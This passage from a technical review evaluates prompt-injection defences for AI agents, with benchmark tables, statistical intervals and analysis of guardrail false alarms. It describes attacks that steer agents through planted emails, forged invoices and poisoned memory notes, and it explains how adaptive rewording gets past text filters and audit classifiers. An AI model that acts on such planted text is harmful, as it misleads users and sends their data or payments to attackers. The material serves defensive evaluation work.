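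AgentDyn doesn't measure how well user confirmation works, because Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking for it. Without that instruction, agents often stopped to ask, which lowered their scores. The TokenWall paper excludes harm that a user authorises after an accurate warning, so neither study tests whether people would reject a plausible forged invoice.

If companies digitally signed their invoices, the guardrail could accept an account number from a bill that provably came from the electricity company. But a signature doesn't establish that the user owes the money. Ma and colleagues give the example of a signed advertisement: its origin is certain, but the user never asked for it. The guardrail would therefore need to check both that the issuer is verified and that the user's request refers to that issuer.

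### Harm without a tool call

An injection can also affect what the agent tells its user. In 23 of the 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE, the agent's reply included a hotel promoted by planted text. The harm involved no tool call, so ROPE had nothing to check. Ma and colleagues describe this as a limitation of any defence that only controls tool calls. Agent-Sentry's threat model also excludes false summaries and phishing links in replies.

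Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, found that models are more vulnerable than ordinary tests suggest to attacks that make a small change to an otherwise normal answer. In their example, a user asks for an announcement of a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. An attacker could try to make the model print an unrelated word instead, or write a normal announcement that gives the time as 11 a.m. Both the model and the user can more easily mistake the second result for a correct answer.

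Gong and colleagues generated attacks of the second kind for ten sets of language tasks, such as question answering and summarisation, and ran them on seven models. They allowed three attempts per case and excluded errors that the model also made without an injection. For every model, attacks aiming for a plausible but incorrect answer succeeded more often than attacks with a fixed, unrelated goal, by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points. Even against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained specifically to resist injection, the success rate was 3.2% for the unrelated goals and 36.7% for the incorrect answers.

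A false reply can lead to a harmful tool call later. Suppose the stranger's email causes the assistant to report that Dana has a new address. The user believes this and types that address in a request to send her the July report. The address now comes from the user, so the call would pass a check on origins. No software in the harness can trace the address back to the email through the user's decision to trust the reply.

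TokenWall's context flows partly address this problem by letting the auditor inspect an email before it enters the agent's working context and remove text that tries to control the agent. But the published criteria for these flows concern instructions, the poisoning of stored state and attempts to trigger tools. They don't require the auditor to check whether a statement is true, so a plain false claim about Dana's address could pass. They also don't require it to compare the agent's reply with the documents it summarises, and CIK-Bench doesn't measure this kind of error.

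### Memory entries that take effect later

An agent with persistent memory can also carry a false statement from one session to another. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, describes the process with two equations:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ is the memory after session t, and τₜ is the record of that session, including the text the agent read. The function U represents what the memory system saves. When the next request xₜ arrives, the function ρ retrieves relevant entries from the earlier memory and supplies them to the agent as cₜ. The attacker adds text to one tool result in one session and changes nothing afterwards.

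For example, a stranger's false note that monthly reports go to an outside archive could enter the agent's memory in July. When the user says in August, "Send the monthly report as usual," the memory system retrieves the note, even though the agent has read nothing from a stranger in that session.

The attacker doesn't need direct access to the memory, because agents save information from their tools as part of normal operation (*When Agents Remember Too Much*, 2026). Retrieval then ranks entries by similarity to the request without checking whether they are trustworthy, so a planted note can rank as highly as a genuine one (*The Price of Safety*, 2026). *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that saving and retrieving more information helps agents with long tasks but also increases their exposure to these attacks. The effects can also accumulate. If the agent writes a new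 note in August based on the false July note, deleting the July note doesn't remove the new one.

A guardrail can check a memory when the agent saves it, when the agent retrieves it, or just before it affects an action. An advantage of checking when the agent saves it is that the text's source is still available. TokenWall checks at this point, because its context flows include writes to memory and installed skills as well as to the working context. It sends such a flow to its larger model if the content could poison memory or change configuration, approvals or future plans.

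In Wang and colleagues' test on CIK-Bench, 11.1% of context-category attacks succeeded against TokenWall, compared with 13.8% against ClawKeeper and 41.7% against OpenGuardrails. TokenWall's rate corresponds to four of 36 cases. The group sizes suggest that those 36 include the 12 cases with nothing planted. If so, the rate among the other 24 could be as high as 17%.

The July note names a destination, which TokenWall's auditor has instructions to look for. A note calling a supplier reliable would be harder to catch because it contains no instruction and changes no address. It could still make the agent less careful with an invoice months later.

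Trust scores for memory entries have a similar problem. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested them on agents that work with health records. A badly chosen threshold either rejected every entry or missed the subtle attacks.

ROPE's designers offer a firmer guarantee for structured records, such as a contacts list or a payment history. If the agent can write a value into a field that the guardrail will later trust, the rule for writing must be at least as strict as every rule that later relies on that field:

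Adm(write) ⊆ Adm(use)

Here Adm is the set of values that a rule accepts. Under this condition, the agent can't save the stranger's address in the contacts list in July and use it as a trusted address in August. Ma and colleagues prove that if the records start clean and every write meets the condition, values from untrusted sources can't enter the trusted fields. They did not test this with memory that lasts across sessions.

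The guarantee is harder to apply to free-text notes, which can mix an address with background information and the agent's own conclusions. The August request also delegates a value, because "as usual" leaves the agent to take the address from memory. If the record of the note's origin is lost, the guardrail cannot tell the archive's address from one the user asked the agent to remember.

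## How much do the reported success rates prove?

Most of these guardrails have low published attack success rates, but each rate comes from one model, one set of tasks and one set of attacks. A guardrail that looks excellent on one set of tasks can be useless on another, even with the same model and attacks.

### The same defence on two benchmarks

CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks in its designers' tests but none of AgentDyn's in later tests. The results for AgentDojo's tool filter, in which a model chooses the relevant tools in advance, differ almost as much between the two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, Shavit found that the filter allowed 6.5% of attacks without lowering utility. On AgentDyn, Wang and colleagues measured a similar attack success rate for the filter while testing ActGuard, but the agent completed only 5.36%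 of its users' tasks under attack.

Those two tests used different models, but Wang and colleagues also ran both benchmarks with GPT-4o mini. Their comparison includes DRIFT, a guardrail that derives its rules from an initial plan and uses a model to review departures from that plan.

| Defence | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: utility under attack | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: utility under attack |
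|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.93% | 36.56% | 51.07% | 35.36% |
| Tool filter | 4.21% | 49.32% | 5.89% | 5.36% |
| PIGuard | 2.30% | 14.91% | 1.43% | 3.21% |
| Progent | 5.16% | 47.84% | 10.71% | 3.75% |
| CaMeL | 0.00% | 23.71% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| DRIFT | 1.90% | 57.85% | 3.57% | 19.11% |
| ActGuard | 0.42% | 59.85% | 2.14% | 47.50% |

For most of these defences, attack success changes little from AgentDojo to AgentDyn, but utility falls sharply. AgentDyn's tasks are about twice as long as AgentDojo's and offer an average of 33 tools rather than 20. Li and colleagues found that the tool filter removes tools that look irrelevant to the request but are needed later. Progent's mistakes in assigning permissions accumulate over a long task until they block almost every useful tool.

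Task length alone can't explain the tool filter's low utility on AgentDyn. Without an attack, the filtered agent completed 94% as many AgentDojo tasks as the undefended one. If the filter were equally likely to ruin each step, it should have kept about 88% of the undefended agent's utility on tasks twice as long, but on AgentDyn it kept 14%. Most of the loss must come from other differences between the benchmarks, such as the need to change plans and follow legitimate instructions from outsiders.

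Those instructions matter most for filters such as PIGuard. On AgentDojo, a defence can discard every outside instruction with little effect on task completion, but on AgentDyn this makes the task fail.

With PIGuard as the defence, eight of 560 attacks on AgentDyn succeeded (1.43%), which is among the lowest rates in the table. But the agent completed its user's task in only 18 cases, compared with 198 when it had no defence. CaMeL's scores of zero on AgentDyn are the same as an agent would get if it took no actions.

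A defence that still lets the agent do its tasks gives a better idea of how hard the attacks are. Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection, completed 53.4% of AgentDyn's tasks under attack. Its attack success rate was 9.0%, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo.

Even two tests on AgentDojo may not be comparable. Wang and colleagues describe the benchmark as having 629 attack cases, but their averages for the undefended agent fit a version with 949. The larger version has many more cases in the office workspace, where attacks succeeded less often than in the other three settings. If the rates within each setting stayed the same, attacks on the undefended agent would have succeeded about 41% of the time in the 629-case version, instead of 33.93%.

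Wang and colleagues advise against comparing published figures across studies, because the studies also differ in their attack wording, agent software and models. Their own comparison holds these conditions constant. But they were testing their own guardrail against other people's, and designers usually know best how to configure the systems they built.

### Eleven cases against thirteen

On CIK-Bench's 88 cases, about 11 attacks succeeded against TokenWall (12.5%) and 13 against ClawKeeper (14.7%). A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with such a count. If p is the observed share, n the number of cases and z = 1.96, its limits are

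[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives about 7 to 21% for TokenWall and 9 to 24% for ClawKeeper, so the data don't establish which guardrail stops more attacks.

Both guardrails were tested on the same cases, which can make a comparison more precise, but not enough here to show which is better. At best for TokenWall, it stopped two attacks that ClawKeeper missed and missed none that ClawKeeper stopped. If the guardrails were equally good, two such differences would both favour the same guardrail half the time. A study using separate cases for each guardrail would need roughly 3,600 cases per guardrail to distinguish true rates this close.

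Small counts also limit what some utility results can prove. ActGuard appears to raise GPT-4o mini's utility on AgentDyn from 46.67% to 48.33% when there is no attack, but that is only one more task out of 60. Its advantage over DRIFT under attack is far more convincing, since ActGuard completed 266 of 560 cases and DRIFT completed 107.

The Wilson formula treats cases as independent, but benchmark cases often share a user task or an attacker's goal. Shavit allowed for shared tasks by resampling whole user tasks, along with all the attacks on each. This gave an interval of 37.6% to 53.2% for the undefended agent's attack success rate of 45.7%. Treating the roughly 490 attack runs as independent would have given about 41% to 50%, which is little more than half as wide.

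### False alarms over many calls

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions, wrongly blocks 0.4% of calls. As an illustration, suppose a coding task makes 200 calls and each has an independent 0.4% chance of a wrong block. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

The true figure may be lower, because false alarms tend to cluster in the same tasks. Shavit's strictest audit flagged 25% of legitimate calls on AgentDojo, where a task takes about 3.5 calls. Independent false alarms would have affected about 63% of tasks, but these affected 40%.

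Under Anthropic's rules, Claude Code returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row. If the classifier's errors were independent, mistaken blocks would cause this in only about one in 80,000 tasks of 200 calls each. If a user sees it happen during legitimate work, the classifier is probably blocking the same kind of action repeatedly.

A second illustration concerns how many alarms are real. Suppose one call in 10,000 is malicious. If π is the share of malicious calls, d the share of those that the guardrail catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

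real alarms / all alarms = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If one call in 10,000 were an attack, a guardrail with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would raise about 40 false alarms and at most one real alarm over those 10,000 calls. Even if it caught nearly every attack, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

If a guardrail sent all its alarms to a person, that person would see about 40 false alarms for every attack it caught, which would encourage approval fatigue.

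The error rates themselves also depend on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation of auto mode, used 128 prompts that made the user's goal clear but left the permitted scope or the risk vague. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the agent took 253 actions, with these results:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Action exceeded what the user had authorised | 27 | 115 |
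| Action was legitimate | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions in this test, compared with 17% in Anthropic's own test of overeager actions. It also blocked 19.8% of the legitimate actions. Even so, 27 of the 49 actions it blocked were unauthorised, because unauthorised actions made up more than half of the test.

Anthropic measured its false-alarm rate on real use, so that rate is probably closer to what most users experience. The independent test is more informative about vague requests. Some of the misses in that test were file edits that the classifier never reviewed, so a better classifier alone would not have caught them.

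### Replays, judges and units

The main results for Shavit's audit and Agent-Sentry both come from recorded runs. Shavit warns that a live agent might find a way around a block, so replaying them overstates security and, if it counts every blocked task as failed, understates utility.

Sequeira and colleagues chose replay because an agent behaves differently each time it runs. With fixed recordings, any difference in results between two versions of Agent-Sentry must come from the guardrail. This makes replay good for comparing versions of one guardrail, but less useful for predicting how often attacks will succeed in use.

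Agent-Sentry's headline result also uses different units. Its 94.3% is the share of injections blocked among those that had already succeeded against an undefended agent, not among all attempts. A rough conversion is

attack success with the guardrail ≈ attack success without it × (1 − share blocked)

If half of all attempts succeed against the undefended agent, about 3% succeed with the guardrail in place. If only 5% succeed against the undefended agent, about 0.3% do with the guardrail. The guardrail is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the agent. Sequeira and colleagues also define utility as the share of legitimate runs that Agent-Sentry allows, so their figure of about 95% can't be compared with the 47.50% of tasks that an agent completed with ActGuard.

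Wang and colleagues let the language model that judged TokenWall's results answer "yes", "partial" or "no", which leaves room for borderline cases. Changing the verdict on three cases could reverse the order of TokenWall and ClawKeeper. A judge that mistook 5% of stopped attacks for successes would add about four cases to each guardrail's count of successful attacks, twice the difference between TokenWall and ClawKeeper. The Wilson intervals don't account for this kind of error.

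AgentDojo's code-based checks avoid this uncertainty. They work when the harm is a specific payment or message, but are harder to apply to a misleading note in an agent's memory.

### Older agents and one familiar attack

Many of these studies use the same attack, a fixed wording supplied with AgentDojo that presents the planted instruction as an important message. Li and colleagues also used it for AgentDyn. They focused on slightly older models because many newer ones had probably been exposed to this wording in training, and they describe AgentDyn's attacks as relatively weak against the latest models.

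A low attack success rate can also come from the model alone. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, so every defence they added to that model appeared almost perfect. Shavit's zero successes in 20 live attacks on GPT-5.2 do not show that the model is safe, since they are compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

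Tests on older models show whether a guardrail can stop an agent that an attacker has already misled. This still matters because someone could find a better attack that misleads a newer model. But the tests can't show how much harm the guardrail would prevent with a current model.

### Attackers who adapt

A filter can pass a fixed test by recognising the wording of one attack. A real attacker can change the wording and try again, often with some evidence of what worked, such as a payment that arrives. Ma and colleagues simulated this by having a separate model revise the planted text over six rounds. It learned how often each version had succeeded, but not which defence it faced. With a GPT-4o mini agent on AgentDojo, success rates rose against these four defences:

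| Defence | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The first three are filters that look for suspicious text. CaMeL and ROPE resisted attacks better because their checks depend on where a value came from, which an attacker can't change by rewording an email. Progent also kept attack success below 8%. CaMeL reduced utility the most on four of the five models, while Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most seven percentage points.

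Ma also led the work on ROPE, so that result needs independent confirmation. But two of the other researchers had helped design PIGuard and DRIFT, and they published poor results for both.

PIGuard's 28.0% is an average over very different tasks. Adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified the whole task, and in 54.2% when the user had left the choice of action to outside text. PIGuard would therefore have scored worse on a benchmark with more open-ended requests.

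A six-round attack made without knowledge of the defence is modest. Ma and colleagues cite a study by Milad Nasr and others in which many published defences failed more than 90% of the time against attackers with large computing resources, access to the model's internals and full knowledge of the defence.

The number of attempts matters even for current models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it up to 150 times, but only 66% at the largest budget tested. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the study states how many attempts the attacker had.

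Some guardrails have been tested with attacks designed against them. Wang and colleagues tried two such attacks on ActGuard, one aimed at the limited capacity of its search and the other at its verifier, and neither raised the attack success rate. Both attacks used prepared text and did not refine it after failures. Progent's designers attacked the model that updates its permissions, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that roughly 0.5–4.2% of those attempts succeeded. AttriGuard faced a harder test, since its 6.6% attack success rate was measured after attackers had refined their text against it.

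Designers who attack their own guardrail know where it is likely to be weak, but they have little incentive to keep attacking until it fails. A low attack success rate from such a test is stronger evidence than a low rate on fixed attacks, but weaker than the same result from an outside team with a large budget.

Shavit did not test adaptive attacks, and Singh and Srinivasa excluded them from their study of approved destinations. TokenWall's designers assume an attacker who knows its public design, but the 88 cases behind its main result come from an existing benchmark and were not written to defeat TokenWall. Its 12.5% therefore doesn't measure how it would perform against such an attacker.
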